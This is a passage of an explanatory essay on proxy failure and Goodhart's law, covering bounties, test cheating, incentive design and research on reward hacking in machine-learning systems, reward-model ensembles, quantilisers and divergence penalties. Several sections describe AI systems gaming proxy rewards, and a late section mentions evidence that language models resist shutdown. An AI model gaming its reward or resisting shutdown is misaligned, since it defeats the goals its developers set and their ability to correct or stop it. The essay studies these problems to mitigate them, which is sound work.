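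Speed also matters in animal signalling, where Harris compares three rates: how fast choosers change their preferences, how fast signals grow, and how fast their production costs fall. If choosers adapt quickly and costs stay fixed, costly signals can remain reliable. If costs fall faster than signals grow, even costly signals can inflate. If choosers adapt slowly, inflated signals persist. Harris notes that nobody has yet modelled how falling costs would cause signals to inflate and be replaced.

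Another commentary describes proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control. In engineering, a controller such as a thermostat compares a measurement with a target and acts on the difference. An adaptive controller also changes its own settings when its actions stop having the expected effect. With this framing, researchers could measure how fast each side moves in the contest between regulator and agents. But adaptation helps only if the regulator has some information about the goal besides the proxy. Officials in Hanoi learned that something was wrong because people saw tailless rats in the streets, which the count of tails could not have revealed.

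Kapeller and colleagues object that many proxies fail without any feedback. A university might measure a scholar's benefit to society by counting public appearances, but this would be a bad measure even if nobody had ever been rewarded for it, since eugenicists had a huge audience in the 1920s. Of the three examples Kapeller and colleagues examine, only the use of citations to judge researchers clearly fits the theory, and they recommend checking John and colleagues' examples in the same way.

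### Whose goal failed?

Calling something a proxy failure requires first naming a goal, as John and colleagues acknowledge, and for animals a biologist has to choose that goal. Peter Nonacs takes a peahen's true goal to be having more grandchildren than other peahens, so he denies that runaway sexual selection is a failure. Nonacs can agree with John and colleagues about everything the peahen does and still disagree about whether the proxy failed.

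Bartlett warns that, without clear principles, researchers may invent whatever goal suits their account. He recommends a test from the philosophers Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich, who count a process as goal-directed if it takes energy and helps the system maintain itself. The test would exclude some arbitrary goals, but it fits eating better than courtship, which may shorten an animal's life.

Fernández-Dols raises a political version of the problem. He argues that the rat bounty was one of the exploitative practices the French used to try to build an ideal France in Asia. French sewers in a tropical city were a perfect home for rats, and the authorities sent local people into the filth to kill them. In his view, the problem was an impossible goal, not a faulty proxy. He thinks residents gamed the bounty to keep everyone happy under unworkable demands rather than out of selfishness. He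 cites an experiment in which participants could earn money by misreporting a coin flip. They cheated when the instructions seemed arbitrarily imposed, but not when they were clear and fair.

Fernández-Dols's argument helps to explain why residents had little reason to share the officials' goal, and the scheme did work well for rat farmers. But his argument doesn't show that the count was sound, because farmed tails would have made it unreliable whoever governed the city. His account of the residents' motives is also conjecture. The two explanations are compatible, and comparing two bounties at the same price per tail could show how much legitimacy matters. If he is right, residents should farm fewer rats under a bounty they helped to design than under an imposed one.

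### Can the law be refuted?

In John and colleagues' account, pressure explains why a proxy diverges from its goal, and if the proxy doesn't diverge, some constraint must have been strong enough to prevent it. This makes the theory hard to refute. Physicists also use two opposing forces to explain why a book stays on a table, but they can weigh the book without waiting to see whether it falls. The theory needs a similar way to measure pressure independently of the outcome.

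The evidence also has a sampling problem. John and colleagues' main table lists 24 examples and cites a source for each claim of failure. They have no matching list of proxies that worked, though they mention that medicines have become far safer under regulation, despite many successful attempts by drug companies to get round the rules. If 1,000 organisations adopted targets, someone could compile a list of 24 failures whether 24 of the targets had failed or 900 had. Such a list shows that proxies can fail in many fields, but it can't show how often they fail.

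A riskier version of the law would require researchers to name three things before a reward begins: the goal, an unrewarded measure of it, and a route that raises only the proxy. They could then predict that if this route costs agents less than serving the goal, and stays open, a larger reward will lead agents to use it more. The rewarded measure should therefore rise by more than the unrewarded one. Two further predictions follow:

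- Closing the route should narrow the gap between the measures even if the reward stays the same.
- If the route costs agents more than serving the goal, they should leave it alone, however large the reward.

A well-run randomised trial would count against this version if the cheap route stayed open, the reward increased and both measures rose equally.

Chicago's results fit these predictions fairly well. Scores rose on the rewarded test, with no comparable jump on the state's own exam, and cheating was more common where it was easier. The gap between official waiting times in English emergency departments and the times patients reported also fits, although patients may misremember how long they waited. A further prediction that the target would harm patients would probably have been wrong, since mortality fell. The evidence therefore supports the prediction of a gap between measures better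 than a prediction of harm, but the support is weak because nobody made these predictions in advance.

### Mechanism, mathematics or description

The cases do not share one mechanism:

| How the proxy and the goal come apart | Cases |
|---|---|
| The top scorers include those with the luckiest errors | Hiring by test score |
| Inherited ways of scoring well spread through a population | Embryos' hormones, weeds, digital organisms |
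| People look for a cheap way to satisfy a known measure | The rat bounty, cheating in Chicago, tax shelters |
| People respond to prices and have no interest in the measure | The Bank of England's M3 |
| The environment changes for unrelated reasons | Jewel beetles on bottles |

The cases within some rows share a mechanism as well as a resemblance. Weeds and digital organisms, for example, both change through variation and selection.

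John and colleagues try to unify the different processes. They distinguish problems of inference, in which the optimiser moves to cases where the proxy is less accurate, from problems of control, in which an action changes the world. They argue that a problem of inference also becomes causal once someone acts on the faulty conclusion. Hiring an overrated applicant does have real effects, but the applicant's luck existed before the employer looked at the scores, whereas the farmed rats existed only because of the bounty. An employer can allow for luck by expecting less of the top scorer, but expecting fewer dead rats per tail would not have stopped the farming.

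There is no common mathematical form yet either. John and colleagues say that existing models tend to be specific to one field, and that it is unclear what a model of their unified mechanism would look like. For selection from a fixed pool, one equation does cover every case. Let w be 1 for each candidate that passes and 0 for each that fails. Then

change in the average of G = Cov(w, G) / average of w

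The goal improves if passing is positively correlated with it and gets worse if the correlation is negative. But this equation holds for all selection, good or bad, so it can't be used to predict which proxies will fail. It also leaves out how the teacher with ten hours a week changes their behaviour in response to a reward. A model of that teacher has to include the time or effort each action takes.

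The cases that meet both of John and colleagues' conditions share a description, which makes them more than a family resemblance. In each case, feedback is based on a proxy, and there is some way to raise the proxy without serving the goal. An investigator can therefore look for the easiest way to do this and find out who can prevent it. The jewel beetles don't belong in this group because they are a case of evolutionary mismatch.

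## Can a better measure prevent the failure?

Blocking the easiest way to game a measure helps only until someone finds the next easiest. A more lasting remedy would be a measure that nobody can raise while setting back the goal. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) found that, for machine-learning systems that learn from rewards, such a measure hardly ever exists unless the system has a limited set of options.

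### Unhackable proxies

A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, and J is the average total reward that a policy earns. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if the available policies include two, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) but J_goal(π′) < J_goal(π)

A proxy is hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ improves the proxy but damages the goal. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it can never damage the goal.

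One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. But a proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it omits the kitchen. To score higher, the robot has to clean at least one more of the counted rooms, and the owner can lose at most a clean kitchen in exchange, so a higher score never leaves the owner worse off.

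This protection disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. On average, it scores 0.5 on the proxy and cleans 1.5 rooms. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, the proxy rises to 1 and the number of clean rooms falls to 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a system can use any stochastic policy, meaning one that may choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the goal does, or if either the proxy or the goal gives every policy the same value. The result also holds if the system is limited to policies that score close to the maximum, or to nearly deterministic ones.

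The reason is that J is a weighted sum of how often the system takes each action in each situation. Suppose the goal is x + y and the proxy is x + 0.9y. Adding 1 to x and subtracting 1.05 from y raises the proxy by 0.055 and lowers the goal by 0.05. If policies can vary slightly in every direction, any mismatch in the relative weights makes it possible to raise the proxy while lowering the goal. The same arithmetic applies to a teacher who can divide the week freely between activities.

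The result is different when the policies are restricted to a finite set, such as the eight combinations of rooms that the robot can clean. Skalse and colleagues prove that every such set has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the goal's ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that they had overlooked, which excludes sets of only two policies. If one of the two is better, a proxy that is not constant either copies the goal's ranking or reverses it. The proof constructs the proxy by adjusting the true goal until two policies tie, so someone who needs a proxy because they cannot write down the goal cannot use this method.

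On the other hand, a hackable proxy may never do any harm. Skalse and colleagues point out that a policy that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty would make a dishwashing robot's proxy hackable, even though the robot is very unlikely to learn such a policy. The definition also treats a loss of 0.05 the same as a disaster. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) offers a much weaker guarantee, which covers only a reference policy and the policy that scores best on the repaired proxy. If the second policy scores higher than the reference on that proxy, it is no worse than the reference by the true goal.

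### Making studying pay better than cheating

A measure that people could game may still work if serving the goal is the easiest way to score well. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, worked out when an evaluator can arrange this. In their model, a person divides a fixed amount of effort between several actions. The evaluator sees only the results, such as test scores, and chooses how to reward them.

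Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to a pupil's test score and an hour of preparing to cheat adds 3. If the test is the only measure, the pupil will cheat under any grading scheme that rewards higher scores, because 40 minutes of preparing to cheat adds as many points as an hour of studying and leaves 20 minutes to earn more.

Now the teacher also marks homework. Studying adds 2 points an hour to both scores, while copying answers adds 3 to the homework score alone. The table shows the grade of a pupil who spends all ten hours on one activity.

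| Weight on the test | Studying | Cheating on the test | Copying homework |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| 50% | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| 0% | 20 | 0 | 30 |

Cheating is the best way to raise the test score and copying is the best way to raise the homework score, but studying is the best way to raise the combined grade. It stays the best as long as the test counts for between one third and two thirds. In general, the teacher can get the pupil to spend all the time studying only if

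(study's effect on the test / cheating's effect) + (study's effect on homework / copying's effect) ≥ 1

The left side is the time a pupil would need to match the points from an hour of studying by cheating and copying instead. Here it is 2/3 + 2/3 hours, or 80 minutes, so studying is faster. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, the time would fall to 48 minutes, and no choice of weights would make studying the best way to raise the score.

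Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that if any scheme in which higher scores never hurt can produce the desired effort, a simple weighted sum can too. So when no weights work, no more complicated scheme of this kind will either, and the teacher has to change what people can do or what the evaluator observes. For instance, if supervision cut the return on cheating from 3 points an hour to 1, the test alone would be enough. This fits Jacob and Levitt's view that ordinary exam security would have prevented much of the cheating in Chicago.

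The model assumes that the evaluator knows every available action and how much it adds to each score, and that people find the best response. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes the second assumption by allowing for people who do not fully understand the rule or the causal relationships involved. A pupil who overestimates how much cheating will raise their grade may cheat even when the weights make studying the better way to raise it.

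### Causes and correlates

An evaluator therefore has to know which actions improve the goal. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the improvement that a rule produces as

improvement = average quality after people respond − average quality before

If this is positive, the rule encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming. One of their examples is a software company that favours applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. The policy may improve the applicants if contributing makes people better programmers, but it won't if good programmers simply tend to contribute more. The company's records could show the same correlation in both cases.

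Miller and colleagues prove that this problem is unavoidable. A method that always found a rule that encourages improvement, or correctly reported that none exists, could also be used to find the direction of every causal link, which observational data alone generally cannot reveal. The method would be applied to each pair of characteristics, A and B, where one causes the other, with people able to change only A. If it found a rule that improves B, then A causes B, and if it found none, B causes A. The proof assumes that whenever A causes B, some change to A would raise the average of B.

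Designing good incentives is still possible. Miller and colleagues stress that the only obstacle is the usual difficulty of establishing causes, which experiments can overcome. For example, the trials of drugs that raise HDL cholesterol suggested that HDL would be a poor target for treatment.

It is tempting to conclude that a good measure should record only causes of the goal. But a test score is an effect of learning, and studying for a test can still be worthwhile. Miller and colleagues give an example in which quality equals a cause X plus chance, and the score equals quality plus more chance. People can change X, the score or both. With one choice of numbers, changing X by a and the score by b costs

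½(a² − ab + 1.25b²)

Each extra point of score is worth 1 to the person. Their best response is to raise the score by 1 and X by 0.5, because improving X makes the score easier to raise. Quality therefore rises by 0.5, even though the evaluator rewards only the score, which is an effect of quality. But the score rises twice as much as quality, so a rule can become less accurate even while it encourages improvement.

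Measuring a cause does not prevent gaming either. Time spent studying causes learning, but a school that rewards study time has to rely on a record, such as a logbook, which pupils can fill in without studying.

### Several measures at once

The homework mark worked because studying raised both scores while each form of cheating raised only one. Kleinberg and Raghavan suggest that a review website could rank restaurants by both ratings and number of visitors. A restaurant can pay for false reviews or for people to check in, but better food improves both measures.

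Extra measures also reduce the effect of luck. If k measures have errors of equal variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the error in their average has variance

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Averaging the measures never removes the part of the error that they all share. The table shows this for the employer who picks the top scorer from 1,000 applicants. The most able applicant has an expected ability of 3.24.

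| Number of tests | Expected ability of the top scorer, unrelated errors | Expected ability, errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 4 | 2.90 | 2.54 |
| Unlimited | 3.24 | 2.65 |

If the errors are correlated, four tests provide most of the benefit of unlimited testing. Gaming can create such correlations. Suppose a pupil can buy answers to both the homework and the test, and each hour spent earning the money adds 2.5 points to each mark. Then 48 minutes of earning money raises the pupil's overall mark as much as an hour of studying, however the teacher weights the two marks.

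Machine-learning researchers can use several measures at once by training a language model against an ensemble, a group of reward models that score the same answers. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares ways of combining the scores. Suppose three reward models give one answer 9, 8 and 2 and another answer 6, 6 and 6. The first answer has the higher average, but the second has the higher minimum. Using the minimum, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average, protects against an answer that only some of the models score too highly.

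When the researchers picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, these two cautious methods showed no decline in the "gold" score, which stood in for the goal as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. Simple averaging led to a decline when 25 per cent of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced the decline but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

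Running several large reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested a design that needs less, in which one network produces three scores through separate final layers. This design reached a gold score similar to that of three complete models. The result is encouraging, since models that share most of a network might be expected to share more mistakes. But the gold scorer was a larger model from the same family as the proxies. If all of them overrated the same kind of bad answer, the mistake would have counted as success in this experiment.

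No way of combining scores helps if every model gives a bad answer 9. As Neth points out, a set of proxies can still miss features that nobody can measure. The theorem about omitted features then applies to the whole set, because a weighted sum of incomplete measures is also incomplete.

### Hidden and randomised criteria

An evaluator who cannot measure everything well can try to keep people uncertain about what will count. Jeremy Bentham recommended this for civil service exams in 1830, reasoning that candidates who could not predict the questions would have to study the whole subject. Bevan and Hood likewise proposed making assessments of English hospitals less predictable.

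Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, analysed when this works. In their model, an employee has two tasks and the employer wants a balance of both. There are two types of employee, who differ in which task they find easier, and only the employee knows their own type. If pay is a known weighted sum of the results, the employer cannot get both types to work on both tasks, even by offering a choice of contracts. Alternatively, the employer can announce two pay formulas, each favouring a different task, and pick one at random without the employee knowing which until the work is done.

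A simplified version shows why this can help. An employee has ten hours and produces 1.5 units an hour on task A and 1 unit an hour on task B. If the employer pays £0.50 for every unit, the employee spends all ten hours on A and earns £7.50. If the employer will instead toss a coin to decide whether to pay £1 a unit for A alone or for B alone, ten hours on A would bring in £15 or nothing. A risk-averse employee whose satisfaction is the square root of their pay will do best with six hours on A and four on B, which brings in £9 or £4.

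The employer gets more balanced work, but the employee is worse off. They value the gamble only as much as a guaranteed £6.25, so the employer may have to pay more to keep them. Two employees who did identical work could also receive £9 and £4 if the employer tossed a separate coin for each.

Ederer and colleagues find that a transparent scheme is always better in any of these circumstances:

- The employee has no private information about which task is easier.
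- The employee does not mind risk enough to work on both tasks.
- The employer gains too little from balance.

They also prove that randomising beats every transparent scheme of this type in some extreme cases, such as when neither task is much easier than the other. If one task is much easier, the employee may accept the risk and concentrate on it anyway. These results come from a model in which the employer already has a measure of each task. Randomising between two tests does not stop an employee from using a trick that works on both.

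Keeping the criteria secret is less dependable than announcing a lottery over them. Kleinberg and Raghavan warn that people can often work out hidden criteria from past decisions, and that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works. Outsiders may waste effort on things that don't count. If the evaluator announces the possible criteria and their probabilities, everyone has the same information, and nobody can learn the result early because the draw hasn't taken place.

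### Replacing the proxy

Another approach is to change the measure as it becomes less reliable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a precise scheme. At each stage, the proxy covers only two features: the one where an extra unit of resources would add most to the goal and the one where it would add least. The optimiser trades one against the other and must leave everything else unchanged. Then the designer chooses a new pair.

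Their recommendation website provides an example. It has four equally valuable features whose squares cannot add up to more than 100, so an extra unit of resources adds most to whichever feature is lowest. Suppose the website starts with plenty of revenue and little community well-being:

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 18 |
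| Trade revenue for well-being | 5.8 | 4 | 4 | 5.8 | 19.7 |
| Trade revenue for engagement | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5.8 | 19.8 |
| Trade well-being for diversity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

The website reaches the best possible state, although no single proxy covers more than half of what matters. With a fixed proxy of revenue plus engagement, it would have ended at 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that the scheme approaches the best state if their compactness condition holds.

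Neth objects that the scheme requires the measurements a proxy was meant to avoid. To choose each pair, the designer must know how much every feature contributes to the goal in the current state, which means measuring the goal itself. Any feature may be needed in a later proxy, so all of them must be measurable. The designer also has to hold the other features constant, which is difficult if nobody can observe them. In the example, a designer who could do all this could have set the website to maximise the total instead.

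The objection defeats the scheme as a general solution, but it doesn't rule out changing proxies. People often discover that a measure has failed without being able to measure the goal precisely, as when residents of Hanoi saw rats without tails. Neth accepts that changing proxies can sometimes avoid failure. He defends critics of AI who demand a harder test once a machine passes the old one, because he thinks they are updating an imperfect proxy for intelligence. But a new measure isn't always better. When officials in Hanoi switched from paying for corpses to paying for tails, they solved their disposal problem but made it possible to collect the bounty without killing a rat.

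### Which remedies last

A new measure removes a particular failure if the harmful behaviour no longer raises the score and further searching cannot find a way to make it do so again. Scoring hens by the cage did this for pecking, because a hen that injured her cage-mates lowered her family's score. Adding tests with independent errors permanently reduces the role of luck in hiring. Randomising the weights in a scoring formula can keep working after everyone understands the method, as long as people dislike the risk and have no trick that succeeds under every formula.

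Other remedies mostly delay the failure. Secret criteria work until they leak, and a new benchmark works until its answers spread. Combining homework with a test makes studying worthwhile only while cheating and copying remain inefficient enough, so a new source of answers can bring the failure back. An ensemble of reward models delays the decline caused by errors that its members do not share, but does not help with errors common to all of them.

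Whether a new measure keeps working depends more on the ways the optimiser can raise its score than on how well the measure correlates with the goal today. If something important cannot be measured, redesigning the score will not protect it. The evaluator then has to restrict what the optimiser may do to it, or limit how strongly the optimiser pursues the score.

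## Does optimising less prevent the failure?

In the example of the faulty scores, a buyer who kept the top 5 per cent of items did well, but one who kept the top 0.1 per cent got only faulty ones. If the damage comes from optimising a proxy too hard, optimising it less may preserve most of the benefit. An employer would do this by tying less pay to the measured result.

### Weak incentives

Economists have long wondered why so many jobs pay a fixed wage, even where the employer could measure output and pay for it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) offers an explanation based on jobs with several parts. In one of its examples, a homeowner who hires a builder to remodel a house can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail.

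The model assumes that the builder will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how it is divided between speed and care. The owner can then ask for a sensible mixture. But any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes an hour spent on speed pay more than an equally tiring hour spent on care, so the builder spends all the time on speed. If work done without care is worthless, the owner does best to offer no bonus.

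This result is extreme because it rests on extreme assumptions. A builder who takes pride in the work would not abandon all care for a few pounds. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that there is more reason to reward the measured task if doing it makes the unmeasured task easier, for example if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach pupils to think for themselves.

Some evidence from business fits the theory. Managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically received no explicit incentive pay, while franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of their sales. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain that franchisees also gain when the restaurant's long-term value rises, so they have less reason to neglect it to raise current sales. They also suggest splitting jobs, giving one worker the easily measured tasks with strong incentives and another worker the rest.

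A distorted measure may still deserve a small reward. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, used a model with several tasks to describe performance measures by two features, distortion and risk. A simple case shows the effect of distortion. An employee puts effort e₁ into one task and e₂ into another. Only the first task has any value to the employer, but the measure also counts the second, at double weight:

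value = e₁

measure = e₁ + 2e₂

cost of effort = ½(e₁² + e₂²)

If the employer pays a bonus of b for each unit of the measure, the employee does best with e₁ = b and e₂ = 2b. The employer has to cover the cost of effort through pay, so the net value is

b − ½(b² + 4b²) = b − 2.5b²

| Bonus rate | Effort on the useful task | Effort on the useless task | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
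| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −1.5 |

The best bonus rate is 0.2. If the measure counted only the useful task, the best rate would be 1 and the net value 0.5. Weakening the incentive therefore prevents a loss but achieves only a fifth of that value. The employer must also know how distorted the measure is, because an employer who thought it was accurate would set the rate at 1 and lose 1.5. A strong incentive may be better when the measure is close to the goal, as waiting times were in English emergency departments.

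### Stopping early

Developers can stop training a machine-learning system before its performance on the goal starts to fall, but they often cannot observe that performance. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that relies on the proxy and an estimate of how far the proxy differs from the goal.

They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. Every policy is then a point in space, and the possible policies fill a region with flat sides. The goal and the proxy are weighted sums of these frequencies, so each rises fastest in one fixed direction. If the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction improves the goal at first. When the path reaches a side of the region, it has to turn and follow that side in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which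 may lower the goal.

For example, suppose x and y cannot be negative and their sum cannot exceed 3. The goal is 2x + y and the proxy is x + 2y.

| Position (x, y) | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Start (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| The path reaches the limit (1, 2) | 5 | 4 |
| The proxy reaches its maximum (0, 3) | 6 | 3 |

The rule is to stop before the first step for which

gain in proxy / distance moved < sin θ × gain per unit of distance in the proxy's own direction

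Here θ is the largest angle that the developers think possible between the goal and the proxy. In the example, θ is about 37 degrees, and its sine is 0.6. Moving straight in the proxy's direction gains 2.24 per unit of distance, so the threshold is 0.6 × 2.24 = 1.34. Sliding along the limit gains 0.71, which is below the threshold, so training stops at (1, 2), where the goal is 4.

The rule works because slow progress means the path has turned far from the proxy's direction, so further training would lower at least one goal within the angle θ. But the actual goal might be a different one. If only y mattered, further training would have raised the goal from 2 to 3, and the rule would have prevented that gain.

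Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments. Without it, the goal rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of their experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but it reduced the reward by an average of 10 to 44 per cent, depending on the environment. They therefore recommend the rule mainly where avoiding the failure is essential.

The guarantee also depends on θ. If the real angle is larger than the developers think, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. They could estimate the angle by having experts judge some of the system's behaviour, which requires measuring the goal at least occasionally.

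### Choosing at random from the better options

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a system called a quantiliser. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantiliser starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q, whereas a maximiser would take the highest-ranked action.

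Suppose one ordinary action in a million is disastrous, and it happens to have the highest score. A maximiser will certainly choose it. A quantiliser with q = 1% chooses from the top 10,000 in every million, so the risk is one in 10,000. In general, no action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was, so

expected harm ≤ ordinary expected harm / q

The buyer who kept the top 5 per cent of items was in effect using a quantiliser. Faulty items rose from one in 1,000 to one in 50, a twentyfold increase, which is the most the formula allows. MIRI adds that quantilising is optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way.

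The guarantee's value depends on how good the ordinary actions are. If they are already harmful, a hundredfold increase in that harm could be disastrous, and if none of them is very good, the quantiliser cannot find anything better. Someone also has to specify the distribution of ordinary actions accurately.

Repeated choices weaken the guarantee further. Suppose a disaster requires three particular steps in a row, and a quantiliser with q = 1% chooses each step separately. Each step can become 100 times as likely, so the whole sequence can become a million times as likely, which could turn a one-in-a-million risk into a certainty. Quantilising over complete plans avoids this multiplication but requires a distribution of ordinary plans.

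Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee also fails if the proxy can undervalue actions without limit. Suppose half of all ordinary actions do 100 units of unmeasured good and the other half do 100 units of unmeasured harm, so their average harm is zero. If the harmful half scores higher on the proxy, a quantiliser that picks from the top 10 per cent will do 100 units of harm every time. The bound assumes that unmeasured effects are never good enough to cancel out the harm in the average.

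Carey tested quantilisers in three simulated tasks, training them to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations. In one task, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward. The system trained to maximise this proxy leaned over and fell. Quantilisers did better than maximisers in all three tasks. They also did substantially better than plain imitation of all the demonstrations in the hopping task, but somewhat worse than it in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

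These results make quantilisers look safer than maximisers, but not clearly better than copying people. According to *When to use quantilization*, the method has an advantage when some fairly common actions do much better than average. If good actions are extremely rare, q has to be tiny to find them, and the limit on harm becomes too loose to be useful.

### Staying near known behaviour

A developer can also let a system optimise freely but penalise it for moving away from familiar behaviour. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base such a penalty on a new definition of reward hacking. The definition requires the proxy to correlate positively with the goal under a base policy, such as the way people usually drive. Reward hacking occurs if optimising that proxy produces a policy that serves the goal worse than the base policy. Fewer proxies count as hackable under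 this definition than under the one by Skalse and colleagues.

The system then maximises

J_proxy − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy has moved:

χ² = average of (new frequency / old frequency) − 1

The average covers the situations and actions that occur under the new policy. A more reliable proxy has a higher r and needs a smaller penalty.

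The chi-squared divergence penalises an increase in rare behaviour much more than the KL divergence that developers of language models often use. If a behaviour goes from one in a million to one in a hundred, it adds about 100 to the chi-squared divergence but only 0.09 to the KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues showed that when scores are heavy-tailed, limiting the KL divergence does not limit the average score. Limiting the chi-squared divergence does limit it, provided that the scores under the base policy have finite variance.

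It also matters what the penalty compares. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time looked close to the base policy when judged only by its actions, but the small differences built up until the patient's glucose was far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore also compare how often each policy leads to each situation.

Their theorem gives a lower limit on the improvement in the goal:

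goal gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. If r is 0.8 and χ² is 1, the proxy has to rise by more than 0.6 to guarantee any improvement in the goal. A rise of 0.8 guarantees an improvement of at least 0.25. The theorem does not ensure that any policy achieves this, so the safe choice may be to keep the base policy. It also gives no guarantee for a policy that does things the base policy never does.

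Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in five environments. In a traffic simulation, the goal was to shorten journeys and the proxy was average speed. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars blocked the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway sped up while other drivers waited indefinitely. The table shows how well four policies served the goal in three of the environments. Numbers closer to zero are better.

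| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy with penalty | Trained on the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |

The penalty prevented reward hacking in the traffic, glucose and pandemic tasks. For traffic and glucose, it also achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement from training on the goal itself. For the pandemic task, it achieved only 11 per cent, perhaps because a good policy there has to differ greatly from the base policy. With language models, where a larger reward model stood in for the goal, the penalty raised the goal score from 16.37 to 16.94, while unpenalised training lowered it to 9.16.

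These results use the best penalty strength for each environment, which the researchers found by measuring the goal. A developer who cannot measure the goal would have to use the formula for λ, which requires an estimate of r. Estimating r also requires some measurements of the goal, but only under ordinary behaviour, where they may be easier to get.

### Noticing that things are getting worse

Neth considers a less technical strategy, in which people optimise the best proxy they have, stop when the goal starts to fall, and then look for a better proxy. They need to know only whether the goal is rising or falling, not its exact value. The strategy cannot guarantee an improvement, since the goal may fall from the start, but it limits the damage.

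Even that much knowledge can be hard to get, especially if the harm appears late. In an earlier example, the goal was M − 0.05M², which peaks at 5 when the proxy M reaches 10. Suppose M rises by 1 each month and people learn about changes in the goal six months late. By the time they notice that the peak has passed, M is 16 and the goal has fallen to 3.2. With a delay of ten months, M is 20 and the goal has fallen to 0. Some harm is also irreversible, as it was for the English eye patients who lost their sight.

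People also have to work out why results on the real goal are getting worse. Neth points out that optimising the proxy may be helping while a natural disaster or an adversary makes things worse. Stopping would then remove the help and leave the cause in place. Outside causes can also hide a failing proxy. For example, a growing economy can raise a firm's profits despite a bad bonus scheme.

Finally, someone must have the power to stop the optimisation. Laws or institutional rules may require officials to keep pursuing a target after they have seen it fail. With AI, the strategy depends on the system allowing people to switch it off. Neth cites some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He still thinks ensuring a system can be switched off is probably easier than designing an ideal proxy for every situation.

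### When rivals keep pushing

People who know when to stop optimising may still lose by stopping. Suppose two firms use the distorted measure from the bonus example, and each can set its bonus rate at 0.2 or 1. Measured output is five times the bonus rate, so either 1 or 5. A customer who sees only measured output awards a contract worth 4 to the firm with the higher figure, or splits it if the firms tie. The table shows what one firm gains, including the net value of its employee's work.

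| | Rival sets 0.2 | Rival sets 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm sets 0.2 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Firm sets 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Each firm does better with the higher rate, whatever its rival does. Both therefore choose it and gain 0.5 each, although each would have gained 2.1 if both had chosen the lower rate. Knowing that the measure is distorted does not change either firm's best choice. Laboratories in Smaldino and McElreath's model of science face similar pressure.

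Competition does not always have this effect. If the contract were worth less than 3.2, neither firm would gain by raising its rate from 0.2 to 1. A customer who could judge the useful work directly would also have no reason to favour a firm for effort on the useless task.

The firms could also agree to keep their rates at 0.2, or a regulator could impose that limit on both. But each firm would still gain by breaking the limit secretly, so someone would have to check how strongly the firms reward the measure. Checking bonus rates would not be enough, because a firm could keep its rate at 0.2 and promote the employees with the highest measured output.
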